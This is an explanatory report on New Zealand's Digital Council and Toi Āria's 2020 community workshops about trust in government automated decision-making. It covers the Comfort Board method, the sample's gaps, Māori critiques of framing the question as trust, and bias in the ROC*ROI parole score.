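# How New Zealand's Digital Council and Toi Āria asked the public about automated decisions

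## Who ran the research, and whom did they ask?

Automated decision-making (ADM) is any decision process in which computer algorithms do part of the work. Government agencies in New Zealand use it to help assess visa applications, judge whether prisoners are ready for parole and prioritise surgical patients. In September and October 2020, Toi Āria: Design for Public Good, a design research unit at Massey University, ran workshops in which about 187 people discussed cases like these. Most came from communities that seldom get a say in how such systems work.

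Toi Āria ran the research for the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand, a group that advised government ministers (Aotearoa is the Māori name for the country). The findings appeared in the council's *Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa* (2020), which went to the minister in late 2020 and to the public in April 2021.

Kris Faafoi, then Minister for Government Digital Services, and James Shaw, then Minister of Statistics, launched the council in February 2020. In a statement published by Scoop as *Digital Experts To Provide Advice On Technological Change*, they asked its seven members to advise on how new technology and new uses of data could improve New Zealanders' lives. The ministers wanted views from communities across the country as well as from experts. An earlier advisory group, which wound up at the end of 2019, had dealt with narrower questions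 about government and industry. The new council could only make recommendations. Its themes were trust in 2020, digital inclusion in 2021 and innovation in 2022, the year it closed.

Trust in digital technology was too big a subject for one year's research, so the council looked for a smaller one within it. On 15 May 2020, members chose automated decision-making (ADM) "as a case study in trust", according to *Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand #weeknotes (5)*, one of the regular public updates by the council's chair, Mitchell Pham. The research question asked what people in New Zealand would need in order to have "the right levels of trust" for society to get the full benefit of digital and data-driven technologies. The phrase "right levels" allows for the answer that some systems deserve less trust than they get.

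Pham (2020), in *Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand #weeknotes (15)*, remarked on how little research dealt with New Zealand, and the council thought that the wider literature, mostly academic, rarely drew on the people whom ADM affects most. The council therefore limited the project to systems that use personal data and directly affect someone's life. It looked mainly at government systems, because the state holds large datasets about individuals and families and its decisions often concern major events, such as a visa application or a parole hearing. The project excluded pricing algorithms, environmental monitoring and predictive maintenance. It also mostly left out the question of how much the officials who buy and run ADM systems trust them. The council hoped its advice would apply to those areas too, but the workshops could not test this.

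### What the council meant by its terms

The council defines an algorithm as the set of instructions a computer follows to solve a problem by analysing data. ADM is broader and covers the whole decision process around the algorithm. A parole board that reads a computer's risk score before making up its own mind is therefore using ADM, and so is a search engine that ranks its results with nobody checking. The council distinguishes these cases in terms borrowed from the Canadian government, saying that an algorithm can *assist* a human decision-maker, by supplying a score or a recommendation, or *replace* one.

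Most New Zealand government uses assisted human decision-makers. The council based this on an official 2018 stocktake, which found that people reviewed and made almost all significant decisions in government agencies. Some systems both assist people and make decisions themselves. *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making* (West, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes one at the Accident Compensation Corporation, the public body that handles injury claims. Its algorithm deals with straightforward claims, cutting the wait in some cases from weeks to seconds, and passes the harder ones to a person.

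The team had more difficulty defining trust. Brown and Pendergrast (2024), two members of the research team, call the process "complex and unresolved" in their seminar slides, *Towards trusted and trustworthy automated decision making in Aotearoa*. The published report defines trust as feeling comfortable and confident when other people's decisions or actions affect you. The council used a sharper definition while the workshops were still running. Pham described trust in October 2020 as whether people are comfortable when they are vulnerable to the consequences of what someone else does.

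The council then dropped the word "vulnerable". It chose the final wording because that seemed the best way to convey a complex topic to a broad audience. The new wording is easier to read, but it leaves out how much is at stake for each person. A patient waiting for surgery and a viewer choosing a film may feel equally comfortable with an algorithm, though the patient has far more to lose. Elsewhere in the report, the council did point out that in most of its cases the organisation using the algorithm had clear power over the person affected.

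Trustworthiness is a property of the system and does not depend on how people feel about it. A trustworthy system is appropriate for its task, reliable, accurate, safe and just, and it guards against bias. Clever branding can win trust for a system that has not earned it, and the council said this was not its goal. A community with a history of being exploited may be slow to trust even a system that works well. The Brainbox Institute, which reviewed the research literature for the council, called a community's underlying willingness to trust "trust propensity". Its review also persuaded the council to talk about trust and trustworthiness instead of "social licence", a term officials had been using for the public's permission to do things with data that would otherwise fall outside accepted norms.

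The Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand did not always make this distinction outside the report. In *A Digital Workshop*, the public invitation to one online session, it promised participants that they would help produce recommendations "to ensure that ADM is trusted", without mentioning whether ADM should be trusted.

### Who did what

Two council members, Marianne Elliott and Colin Gavaghan, led the project, and Victoria Wray of the Department of Internal Affairs coordinated it. Outside partners did most of the work. At Brainbox, Tom Barraclough and Curtis Barnes wrote the first literature review, interviewed people with a stake in the subject and advised on the fictional scenarios that participants would discuss. Te Kotahi Research Institute, at the University of Waikato, wrote a second review, covering Māori perspectives, including the argument that Māori should control data about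 Māori. The institute also facilitated a wānanga, a Māori forum for discussion and learning, with Māori technology experts on 21 October 2020.

Toi Āria's team, led by Anna Brown, designed and ran the workshops. Participants stood on a floor mat called the Comfort Board to show how they felt about each scenario. Anna Pendergrast and Kelly Pendergrast of the consultancy Antistatic wrote the final report and advised on its recommendations. What participants said therefore went through several people before it reached the minister. The analysis included reading the full transcript of every workshop, which gave some protection against distortion.

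### Finding the participants

Pham (2020), in *Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand #weeknotes (19)*, explained that the council wanted to hear from people whom officials hear from less often and whom ADM is most likely to harm. Pham named Māori, Pasifika (people of Pacific Island descent), refugees and migrants, young people and disabled people. Toi Āria approached charities and advocacy groups, which found participants among the people they already worked with rather than by random selection.

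The Pendergrasts later explained this approach in New Public's *Can New Zealanders trust an automated government?* Many of these communities had given their time to researchers, government and nonprofits before and had seen little come of it, so the team had to earn some of their trust before it could ask about trust in algorithms.

The team first met Pacific youth leaders in Wellington. Toi Āria's *Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa* includes a photograph of a Pasifika workshop there dated 9 September. Later that month the team spent a week in Christchurch, which Pham described in *Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand #weeknotes (22)*. It met young people with experience of state care through VOYCE Whakarongo Mai, an organisation that advocates for them. It also held sessions with leaders, young people, and women with migrant and refugee backgrounds,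 all from what New Zealand officials call ethnic communities. The government's Office of Ethnic Communities helped to arrange these sessions. The term "ethnic communities" covers people of Asian, African, Middle Eastern and Latin American background, among others.

There were also workshops in Palmerston North, where, by Pham's account, participants included Māori and young people. The Highbury Whānau Centre and Te Tihi o Ruahine Whānau Ora Alliance were among the organisations that helped. Whānau is the Māori word for family, including extended family. One group was made up of Whānau Ora navigators, who help whānau set goals and deal with health and social services. They differed slightly from the other participants because they could describe how official data had affected many families besides their own.

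Blind Low Vision NZ helped with a workshop for blind and vision impaired people. Members of the general public could sign up for sessions such as the online one on 12 October at NetHui, a gathering of people interested in the internet. NetHui was a convenient place to find volunteers, but its attendees are not very representative of the public.

At the wānanga on 21 October, Brown counted thirteen workshops, or about fourteen people in each. West and colleagues list ten groups, while the council's final report lists nine. The council's list leaves out taxi drivers, though the report's acknowledgements thank "the Hutt City taxi community" (Hutt City is next to Wellington). The drivers almost certainly took part. The council may have included them in the "general public", in which case nobody can distinguish their views from anyone else's.

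### Who was in the room

Participants answered a few questions about themselves. For ethnicity they could choose more than one answer, and the table gives the six most common.

| Question | Answers | Left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group | New Zealand European 54, Māori 38, other 21, Indian 20, Samoan 12, Middle Eastern 7 | 14 |
| Age | under 18: 3; 18–24: 53; 25–34: 29; 35–44: 28; 45–54: 25; 55–64: 18; 65 and over: 13 | 14 |
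| Gender | female 99, male 69, gender diverse 2 | 14 |
| Home | urban 153, rural 18 | 14 |
| Confidence with digital technology | limited 10, fair 54, very good 65, excellent 38 | 14 |
| Disabled or has an impairment | yes 22, no 67 | 98 |

These figures add up to 187 people when combined with the few who preferred not to say or gave another answer. The text of the same report gives 186, as does Massey University's *Research shows trust needed in digital tech* (2021). The Pendergrasts use 187.

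The disability row is more of a problem. Fourteen people left each of the other questions blank, so at least 84 people who filled in the rest of the form skipped this one. Reluctance seems unlikely to explain a gap that large, and some workshops may have used a form without the question. The count of 22 is therefore a minimum, and a percentage based on it would be misleading.

Three of the groups had "youth" in their names, but only three participants gave an age under 18, so the young people in these workshops were mostly young adults. More than 60 per cent of those who rated their confidence with digital technology called it very good or excellent. The project set out to find people badly affected by automated systems, and it seems to have found relatively few who also struggle with computers.

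### What the sample can support

The council acknowledged that its participants could not statistically represent the country, which it attributed partly to Covid-19 restrictions and partly to limited resources. But it had not been aiming for a representative sample. A random sample of 187 New Zealanders would probably include only a handful of people who grew up in state care or arrived as refugees, and they would be scattered among people with much less at stake.

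One of the workshops gives some support to this choice. Pham reported that participants from the disabled community had less trust in an algorithm that ranks patients for surgery than in one that helps decide who may enter New Zealand. One participant suggested this was because the surgery algorithm could affect them, while the immigration one could not. If people judge a system more strictly when it is more likely to affect them, a survey of the general population will tend to make ADM look more acceptable than it is to the people it affects. Because participants were chosen for their exposure, the workshops can show which worries exist and the reasons for them, but not how common they are. The council also assumed a person's exposure from their group, and the published questions do not cover whether an algorithm had ever scored the participant.

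The workshops had gaps even by the council's own standards. The council held no dedicated workshops for people in Auckland, the largest city, where the government had extended its Covid-19 alert levels in August, as Pham noted at the time. It also held none for rural people, or for disabled people other than those with impaired sight. Some of these people still took part. Eighteen participants lived in rural areas, and people in several groups identified as disabled. Anyone in the country with an internet connection could also join an online session, but the number of Aucklanders who did is unknown because the tables record location only as urban or rural.

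The council tried to make up for this outside the workshops. It consulted the Disabled People's Organisations Coalition, held two town hall meetings with Māori stakeholders and another with Pasifika community representatives, and interviewed experts in New Zealand and abroad. Pham (2020), in *Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand #weeknotes (24)*, also promised events where interested groups could discuss the findings before anyone drafted the report.

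All this probably improved the advice, but it could not fill the gaps in the sample. According to Pham, the meeting with the coalition came a week after the council had spent a day working through its findings, and by then the council was looking for recommendations. The town halls covered digital issues in general, such as how to bring young Māori together with technology companies. Nobody at those meetings stood on the mat and worked through the scenarios the way the workshop participants had.

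## How did the workshops work, and was trust the right thing to ask about?

Each workshop brought together people from one group or community, in a community centre, an office or a Zoom call. It opened with a welcome, introductions and shared kai (food), as the Pendergrasts recalled in New Public. People then split into small groups, each with one or two facilitators. Toi Āria promised to report participants' comments anonymously so that they could speak frankly. The facilitators talked about "algorithms" because most people know that word better than "automated decision-making". The Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand explained the word in its public invitation to an online session, using familiar examples such as Netflix, Google and online passport applications.

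A facilitator read out a scenario, a short fictional story in which an algorithm influenced what happened to someone. Participants considered how much they trusted this use of an algorithm and how much benefit they saw in it, then stood on the Comfort Board where it matched their view. The second half of the story raised a further issue, and they considered their comfort again. They then suggested what would make them more comfortable. In the last activity, participants discussed the suggestions, grouped them into themes and picked the ones that mattered most to them.

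### The Comfort Board

The Comfort Board is a printed floor mat with two scales, one for trust and one for benefit, each running from 1 (low) to 7 (high). A diagonal line runs from "very uncomfortable", where both scores are low, to "very comfortable", where both are high. According to notes on the design drawing, the mat should be light enough to take on a plane, and people should be able to walk on it without slipping. Charts of this kind more often plot benefit against risk, but Toi Āria's *The Comfort Board* explains that the designers replaced risk with trust.

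In an invented example, Ruth and Sam hear about an algorithm that ranks patients for surgery, and both give it 6 for benefit because it could shorten the queue. Ruth also gives it 6 for trust and stands near the "very comfortable" corner. Sam gives it 2 for trust. If the two scores count equally, Sam is at the midpoint of the comfort scale, between "uncomfortable" and "comfortable". The facilitator can see that telling Sam more about shorter queues will not help much, and can ask what would make the system easier to trust. Someone who gave it 6 for trust and 2 for benefit would be just as comfortable as Sam, but for the opposite reason, and a question about comfort alone would not reveal this difference.

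The board does not fit the council's definition of trust very well. Data Futures Partnership's *Trusted Data Use Guidelines For Aotearoa New Zealand* (2021) defines comfort as a combination of trust and benefit, and the board works the same way. The council instead defined trust itself as feeling comfortable and confident, and Pham wrote that the board measured "levels of trust". But a patient who badly needs an operation may accept an algorithm without trusting it. West and colleagues make a similar point about Facebook, which people may keep using because it is useful, even though they are uneasy about sharing their data. So a participant who moved towards the comfortable corner had not necessarily come to trust the system more.

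Toi Āria used Zoom and Miro, a shared digital whiteboard, for the online workshops, where people could no longer walk across a mat to show a change of mind.

### Earlier uses of the board

Toi Āria developed the board in 2016 for the Data Futures Partnership, an independent body that the government had asked to write guidelines on the use of personal data. The project, Our Data, Our Way, opened to the public on 2 February 2017 with an online tool and a month of workshops, according to Scoop's *Opportunity for Kiwis to have their say on personal data use* (2017). Toi Āria's *Our Data, Our Way* reports 27 workshops with 379 participants, from Whangārei in the north to Invercargill in the south. About 4,000 more people responded online. The scenarios covered health data, education data and the Internet of Things (everyday devices that collect and send data).

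During an early trial, a Māori participant objected to instructions that assumed each person would answer as a single "I", which he considered a Pākehā (European New Zealander) way of thinking. "I don't see myself or my community in this," he said. Toi Āria rewrote the script so that facilitators told participants they could answer from their own point of view, their family's, their community's or the whole country's, and could weigh up as many of these as they liked.

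The new script was an improvement, but a participant can still stand in only one place. Someone who expects an algorithm to help them personally but harm their community has to average the two, or choose one and explain the other aloud.

In 2018 Toi Āria took the method to the United States for workshops on algorithms in child welfare services, working with Auckland University of Technology and two American universities, according to Toi Āria's *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*. The full paper of the same name (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) covers workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare services, agency employees and service providers. General distrust of the existing system was a major reason people were less comfortable with algorithms.

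The wording of a message also mattered a great deal. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) reported that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But when the same offer mentioned a 1 in 5 chance that the mother would lose her child to state care, they took it as a threat. They did not want the offer to mention a statistical tool at all. People's comfort with the New Zealand scenarios may also depend on the wording, which is a reason to read those results with caution.

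### The six scenarios

The council's research team based its six scenarios on real uses of algorithms, drawing on Brainbox's literature review and public information. Participants were to imagine themselves or their whānau in each one.

| Scenario | Real system | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Recommendations on music and film streaming services | The service uses your data to choose what to show you | You give it more information to improve its suggestions |
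| Recruitment | Search engines and software that filters CVs | A search engine sorts job results and collects your data | An algorithm filters your CV |
| Youth support | The Ministry of Social Development's tool for finding young people who may end up outside education, work and training | Your teenager leaves school and gets an offer of help because of a risk score | How accurate the score is, and what the help achieves |
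| Immigration | Immigration New Zealand's risk analysis of visa applications | The algorithm helps officials decide faster | How the assessment works if the applicant appeals |
| Health | A nationally recognised tool that district health boards used for waiting lists | The algorithm ranks patients | The ranking takes account of Māori and Pacific health indicators |
| Criminal justice | The Department of Corrections' ROC*ROI score, which informs parole and other decisions | The algorithm estimates the risk of reconviction and imprisonment | Whether the score is statistically and socially fair |

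Some of these systems were already controversial. West and colleagues note that ROC*ROI draws on the criminal histories of more than 130,000 offenders. The Department of Corrections had justified it partly as a way to correct bias, arguing that statistics were more accurate than the judgement of probation officers and psychologists, who might rely on ethnic stereotypes. Tom Hemopo still brought a claim about it to the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears complaints that the Crown (the New Zealand state) has breached Te Tiriti o Waitangi, its 1840 treaty with Māori. The second half of the scenario, on fairness, introduced participants to this dispute.

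The health scenario shows how the two halves worked together. In the version Pham described, you are waiting for a kidney transplant. An algorithm gives you a priority score based on how urgently you need surgery and how much you would benefit compared with other patients. You decide how much you trust this and how much good it does, then take your place on the mat. In the second half, the ranking also takes account of Māori and Pacific health indicators, to make it more equitable. The health board says it will set up Māori and Pacific clinical leadership and advisory groups.

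You may now want to move. Perhaps you were happy for a computer to compare patients' medical needs but doubt that ethnicity should affect the result. Or you may have distrusted the first version because it ignored why some groups are in worse health. The first half is mainly about whether an algorithm should rank patients at all, and the second is about what a fair ranking would take into account.

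### What the scenarios left out

Pham explained that the scenarios deliberately had "information gaps" to provoke discomfort, so that participants would state their concerns and conditions in their own words. The kidney scenario, as Pham described it, mentions how much a patient will benefit but not how that is measured or whether age counts. One young person with care experience responded to the health scenario by asking for a list of the variables that decide the order of patients. In the printed first half of the media scenario, the streaming service studies your viewing habits to keep you as a subscriber. The text doesn't mention how long the service keeps the data or who else can see it.

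This is a good way to find out what people want to know, because participants had to notice for themselves what was missing. A questionnaire with a box for "more transparency" would have suggested the answer. But some of their discomfort came from the gaps in the stories. Someone who has had bad experiences with government agencies will probably assume the worst about whatever a story leaves out, while someone who has had good experiences may not notice the gap. A low position on the trust scale is therefore weak evidence about the real waiting list or the real parole score, whose rules may be better or worse than people imagined.

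The final report does not give board positions or count how many people held each view. The council writes that "many" participants had very low trust in government agencies and that "some" were surprised to learn that agencies used algorithms at all. It labels quotations by group and scenario, so readers cannot tell whether two quotations came from the same person. This protects people's privacy, but it also prevents anyone outside the project from checking how widely a group shared an opinion.

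Counts could have been useful even in an unrepresentative sample, because the same people considered both halves of each scenario. If most of a group had moved when the waiting list took account of Māori and Pacific health, that would have been evidence that the change mattered to them. The counts would have needed careful interpretation, since people standing on a mat can see where everyone else is and may follow their friends.

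The quotations do show why people disagreed. One member of the public found the health board's plan for Māori and Pacific leadership reassuring. A Whānau Ora navigator thought it was a token gesture, because the health board would set up the groups and Māori would not lead them. An average score would have hidden this disagreement. The two comments are enough to show that an advisory group can fail to win trust if the wrong people create it, and that a health board planning one should ask who will lead it.

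### From transcripts to themes

Participants did the first round of analysis themselves by grouping and ranking their suggestions, which limited how far the researchers could impose their own categories. The research team then read the full transcripts, spent a day working through the material together and carried out what the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand calls an in-depth theme analysis of the suggestions for increasing comfort. The team compared the results with the two literature reviews, the Māori experts' advice and interviews with specialists in Canada, the United Kingdom and Singapore. The council used two workshops with senior New Zealand officials to test its thinking on recommendations.

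The council does not explain how often an idea had to come up before it counted as a theme, or how the team settled disagreements about what a comment meant. On 8 October, before the last workshops, an update published by NZTech (2020), a technology industry association, already mentioned participants' worry that algorithms make assumptions based on people's deficits and ignore their strengths. The same concern is prominent in the final report. It may have been a strong theme from the start, but researchers who have published an early finding may also be quicker to notice it in later transcripts.

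Brown and Pendergrast themselves later listed some limits of the approach. One was the switch in language from ADM to "algorithms". Another was the question of who does the research, since a researcher's background affects what they ask and hear. A third was the difficulty of designing a discussion to suit the public when the government needs the answers.

### The Māori experts' objection

The most serious criticism came at the wānanga on 21 October at Waipapa Marae, a Māori communal meeting place. Officials, Brainbox and Toi Āria presented their work in the first half, and Māori researchers, technologists and community members discussed it with them. By then Toi Āria had held its thirteen workshops, so the experts' advice could affect the report but not the questions participants had answered.

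Part of the problem was the word "trust". West and colleagues say that te reo Māori, the Māori language, has no single word that is fully equivalent. The claim made at the wānanga that it has no word for trust is too strong if it means that the subject can't be discussed in Māori, since Pham reported around twenty Māori words that "speak to" trust. A discussion that started from one of these words might have gone differently. Some at the wānanga thought that a proper discussion of Māori perspectives should take place entirely in te reo Māori.

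The experts also thought that asking whether Māori could trust the government's use of ADM was the wrong question. Brainbox had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable in the face of risk while still expecting a good outcome, and the experts considered it unreasonable to expect this of Māori given how the Crown has treated them. One participant said it was hard to trust automated decisions when "manual decision-making was never trustworthy". The experts also warned against treating low trust as a deficit in Māori. They thought trust had to go both ways, which Pham recorded as "We will trust the government when they trust us." They said the government had often ignored or played down Māori advice about what would work for Māori.

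The council's research question is open to this criticism, despite its careful phrase "right levels of trust", because it assumed that the aim was to get the full benefit of the technology. The workshops also asked what would make people more comfortable with a system, which is an awkward question for someone who thinks the system should not exist. People still said so, including one participant in the Māori and Pacific youth workshop who said of the parole algorithm, "Remove this algorithm."

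Asking individuals how comfortable they feel can also miss harm to a group. West and colleagues give the example of a national police programme that tests wastewater for methamphetamine and other drugs. The results don't identify individuals, so the programme complies with privacy law, but they describe whole communities and can lead to closer surveillance of them. A resident might feel comfortable because nobody can trace the results to their house, even though the neighbourhood as a whole is worse off.

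### Cultural licence and mana-mahi

Māori critics had raised this problem three years earlier about Our Data, Our Way, the project for which Toi Āria created the Comfort Board. The project had relied on social licence, or public permission. Te Mana Raraunga (2017), the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, which campaigns for Māori control of data about Māori, pointed out that social licence has no legal basis and can be lost. It proposed adding *cultural licence*, which depends on the collective trust of iwi (tribes) and Māori as partners to Te Tiriti. Under cultural licence, the comfort of many individuals is not enough. Iwi and Māori would also need access to data for their own decisions and a say in how others obtain and use it. *Maori Data Futures* (2018), a set of presentation slides, links cultural licence to the effect of data sharing on the treaty relationship between the Crown and iwi.

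The Data Futures Partnership accepted some of this. It acknowledged that many participants understood "people" to mean a family or community as well as an individual, and its 2021 guidelines have a section on the case for cultural licence. But seven of the eight questions the guidelines tell organisations to answer are in the first person singular, such as "Is data about me secure?", so the participant who could not see his community in the original script could have made the same complaint about them.

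The wānanga report uses another alternative, the mana-mahi framework from the charter of Te Mana Raraunga. In this framework, mana (power and authority) covers governance and mahi (work) covers practice. Two Māori bodies were already using it to divide up their work on data, and West and colleagues judged its six principles broad enough for ADM.

Three principles belong to mana. *Whanaungatanga* (obligations) requires the government to be open about the systems it uses and the companies that build them. *Rangatiratanga* (authority) is about who decides. One suggestion was a forum of iwi with the first right of refusal to build proposed systems. *Kotahitanga* (collective benefits) is about whose purposes a system serves and whether Māori gain from it as a group.

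The other three belong to mahi. *Whakapapa* (relationships, or genealogy) involves tracing a decision back to its origins, including whose data went into the model and who chose what to measure. *Manaakitanga* (reciprocity) means that Māori should know what data exists about them and that government should share power with them. *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) means that someone must look after an algorithm once it is in use. One participant said, "You don't leave a carving alone in the rain," comparing this duty to caring for a carved post received as a gift.

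For a surgical waiting list, these principles would raise questions about who set the criteria, whose health records the designers used and who has the power to change the ranking. These questions are about the health board's conduct, whereas the Comfort Board starts from the patient's feelings. They are also harder to answer in an afternoon. The experts noted that any central Māori body overseeing ADM would need a mandate from iwi and hapū (the kin groups that make up an iwi), and suggested that oversight could instead be local. Mana-mahi was not part of the workshop design, so it is unclear how well it would work with people new to the subject.

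The Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand accepted much of the criticism. Its final report described the mana-mahi framework and conceded that trust might not be the best way to frame the issue in some contexts. But the council defended its question as "a starting point" that left participants room to raise whatever else mattered to them. The transcripts support this defence up to a point, since participants talked about power, racism and who should lead projects, none of which appears on the board. The defence is a weaker answer to the experts at the wānanga, who wanted a part in choosing the starting point. The Pendergrasts later went further than the council, writing in New Public that the project's central question "wasn't well suited" to discussing the issues from Māori perspectives, and that trust was not the key issue for Māori in dealing with relationships and power.

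## What did participants say about trust, fairness and human oversight?

When judging an algorithm, participants usually wanted to know which agency ran it, where its data came from and what would happen to people after the decision. A member of the general public discussing visas said the algorithm "has only ever been designed to be part of the system". In the youth support scenario, a risk score prompts an offer of help to a teenager leaving school. One young person with care experience was less concerned with what the score measured than with "what they're doing afterwards". The Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand found that comfort tended to be low when people thought the help was ineffective, even if the algorithm worked as intended.

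Participants also disagreed about how an agency should offer that help. Pacific youth leaders thought contacting a young Pasifika person alone would not work, and going through church and family would be much better. Discussing the same scenario, one of the ethnic community youth wanted agencies to get consent before looking into anyone's personal information, and worried about leaks. It would be hard to satisfy both, because involving a teenager's church means telling more people about the teenager.

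Some participants distrusted the people instructing the computer rather than the computer itself. Pham reported that one person in the workshop for disabled people trusted algorithms but not necessarily the criteria fed into them, saying "An algorithm is just a fancy calculator". Brown and Pendergrast quote a similar view from the immigration scenario, without naming the speaker's group: "It's the decisions that I'm dubious about".

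### Why trust in government was so low

The council noticed very low trust in high-stakes government uses of algorithms, especially in the workshops with Māori, Pacific, and blind and vision impaired people.

One blind or vision impaired participant distrusted the surgical waiting list. This person suspected that the health professionals behind it had not consulted disabled people and had a different idea of "quality of life" from theirs. That could affect the ranking, because a blind patient may get a lower score if the person who decides what counts as a benefit from surgery thinks life without sight is a poor one.

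Māori distrust of official data is much older than algorithms. West and colleagues trace it to the colonial period, when missionaries collected information that labelled Māori as brutes or noble savages. They also cite a 1988 report in which Moana Jackson warned that researchers and the media were using statistics about Māori offending as if the statistics explained the offending.

At the wānanga, Anna Brown listed seven reasons for low trust that had come out of the workshops:

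- The public had little information about the systems and little understanding of them.
- Data was a poor guide to people's real circumstances.
- Decisions often relied on data about people's deficits.
- People could not see or control their personal data, or be sure it was secure.
- The systems reinforced existing inequities.
- People mistrusted government agencies.
- People mistrusted political influence on how government used algorithms.

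Brown did not list computer error, so better software would address only some of these complaints. People might be no happier with a more accurate model if the same agency ran it.

Distrust can also make the data less accurate. A participant in the youth support scenario said government records about communities that have long distrusted the Crown "will contain lies", because people do not feel safe telling officials the truth. For example, a parent who fears losing a child may hide a problem at home. The agency then calculates a score from a false record, and if the resulting decision is bad, other families have another reason to withhold information.

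Private companies also drew suspicion. In the recruitment scenario, a woman with a migrant or refugee background doubted that anyone could guarantee confidentiality, whatever they promised.

People were also warier of systems that might affect them. Participants in the workshop for disabled people trusted the health algorithm less than the immigration one, and one explained, "the closer it is to you, the more careful you are". This is plausible but may not be the whole explanation, since the participants also objected to how health professionals judge quality of life. They may have known more about what could go wrong in a hospital than in a visa office.

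### The feedback loop in the parole scenario

A member of the general public made the most detailed argument about fairness when discussing parole. This participant trusted algorithms to check whether a stamp was the right way up, but could not imagine a parole algorithm whose data did not come from past decisions. Data on reoffending depends on who gets caught and convicted, a process the participant considered heavily biased in New Zealand, and an algorithm that learned from that data "would just self-perpetuate", the participant said.

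Suppose prisons release 1,000 people from each of two communities, and 300 people in each group commit another crime. Police watch the first community more closely and catch 200 of its reoffenders, but only 100 in the second. The records show reconviction rates of 20 per cent and 10 per cent, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. An algorithm that learns from these records will rate people from the first community as twice as risky. If probation officers then supervise those people more strictly, they will detect more of their offences, and the next set of records will seem to confirm the algorithm's rating.

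The participant added that using only last week's decisions would not help. Others who discussed the same scenario had more faith in updating. One of the Pacific youth leaders thought the system dated from 2001 and needed an update because people and society's values change. The participant in the Māori and Pacific youth workshop who wanted the algorithm removed, and saw "the system being built for us to lose", asked officials to at least explain it and say when they would update it. Updating can remove outdated assumptions, but if policing stays the same, new convictions will carry the same bias as old ones.

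A high score may lower someone's risk of reconviction if it gets them into a rehabilitation programme that works. Whether the loop does harm therefore depends partly on what officials do with the score.

### ROC*ROI and the Waitangi Tribunal

The parole scenario was based on ROC*ROI, short for risk of reconviction and risk of imprisonment. The Department of Corrections calculates this score from facts a person cannot change, such as their age at first conviction and their past sentences, to estimate the chance that they will return to prison on a new conviction within five years. Probation officers use the score in their reports to judges before sentencing, and it also informs parole decisions and the choice of programmes for each offender.

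The original formula also included ethnicity, so being Māori raised a person's score. Tom Hemopo filed a claim with the Waitangi Tribunal on behalf of the iwi Ngāti Kahungunu, arguing that this was discriminatory. The Department of Corrections changed the formula in 2004, before the hearing that December. Ethnicity was so closely correlated with other variables that the department could reduce its effect to zero, adjust the remaining weights and keep the score as accurate as before.

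The tribunal's summary, published as Scoop's *Offender Assessment Policies Report* (2005), said there was no evidence that ROC*ROI caused prejudice to any Māori individual or group. The tribunal did find breaches of the Treaty over another tool, which assessed the cultural needs of Māori offenders. Corrections had developed that tool without consulting Māori communities.

West and colleagues argue that removing ethnicity from the formula did not solve the problem, because if the score stayed just as accurate, the other variables must be acting as proxies for ethnicity. Suppose that police arrest young Māori more readily than other teenagers. Age at first conviction would then partly measure ethnicity, and an auditor would have more trouble finding the bias because the formula no longer includes ethnicity explicitly.

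This is a good argument for auditing the remaining variables, but it does not prove that all of them are unfair. Someone's age at first conviction may also predict reconviction for reasons unrelated to the police. To separate the two effects, an auditor would need a measure of offending that does not depend on arrests, such as a confidential survey.

Hemopo also tested the tool by entering details for two people that were identical except for ethnicity. The Māori offender still got a higher score. West and colleagues call this unsurprising, but proxies can't explain the difference, because they were the same for both people. Either ethnicity still had some influence or there was a problem with the tests, and a proper audit should have established which.

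Hemopo later brought another claim, about Māori reoffending rates. The Waitangi Tribunal (2017) found that the Crown had breached its Treaty obligations by failing to give priority to reducing these rates. Māori were then half of New Zealand's prisoners but 15 per cent of its population, so any error in scoring Māori offenders affects a large share of the people in prison. The figures do not show how much of this overrepresentation comes from policing.

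### Records of people at their worst

Whānau Ora navigators objected to "deficit data", the council's term for records that agencies make when people are in difficulty or need help. During the health scenario, one navigator described asking the government benefits office for data on the progress of several whānau who had come off the benefit. The office had none because it stopped recording data about people when their payments ended.

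These records cover the months when a family was struggling but not the years when it was doing well, so an algorithm trained on them has little chance of learning what recovery looks like. One navigator advised, "Focus on what matters to us, not what's the matter with us."

Several young people worried that records would follow them for life. In a discussion of youth support, a participant in the Māori and Pacific youth workshop asked whether childhood factors beyond their control would always count against them: "I was so young, just a kid." In the parole scenario, a young person with care experience thought the system should take into account whether someone is "actually changing in jail". That is a fair criticism of ROC*ROI, which uses age at first conviction, something a prisoner cannot change.

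More data might give a fairer picture, but it would also mean more surveillance. One young person with care experience would have been happier with the youth support score if it drew on sources beyond government, because they thought government put people in boxes and ignored their potential. But someone who worries about how long records last may not want an agency to collect school reports and references as well.

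Participants also thought the people who build algorithms had too little in common with the people the algorithms score. A member of the public liked the idea of finding teenagers who needed support but suspected that "white middle-aged men" had designed the algorithm. In the health scenario, a blind or vision impaired participant said algorithms were only as good as their designers, though machine learning might help. The participant who described the feedback loop would probably have disagreed, because a system that learns from past decisions can pick up their bias regardless of who designed it. A more diverse team might notice the bias sooner but would still need better data.

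Some experts at the wānanga questioned whether bias was always bad. They thought people could use it deliberately to support a Māori view of the world. They also asked whether an algorithm should reflect the world as it is or the world its makers want to create.

### When people wanted a human

Participants were fairly comfortable with algorithms for simple, low-risk jobs. One of the Māori and Pacific youth, discussing recruitment, thought an algorithm was good for "things like buying petrol" but not for "things about people". A member of the public discussing immigration wanted the algorithm to do "a perfect job" of simple yes/no tasks, but wanted "a human in the mix" for anything more nuanced. Another said the immigration service was overloaded and that faster processing would free up resources.

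A single decision can involve both kinds of task. One participant in the recruitment scenario trusted an algorithm to match "hard skills", such as experience with certain software, but not to judge softer ones. An employer could follow this advice by having a computer check for a required licence and a person read the rest of the application.

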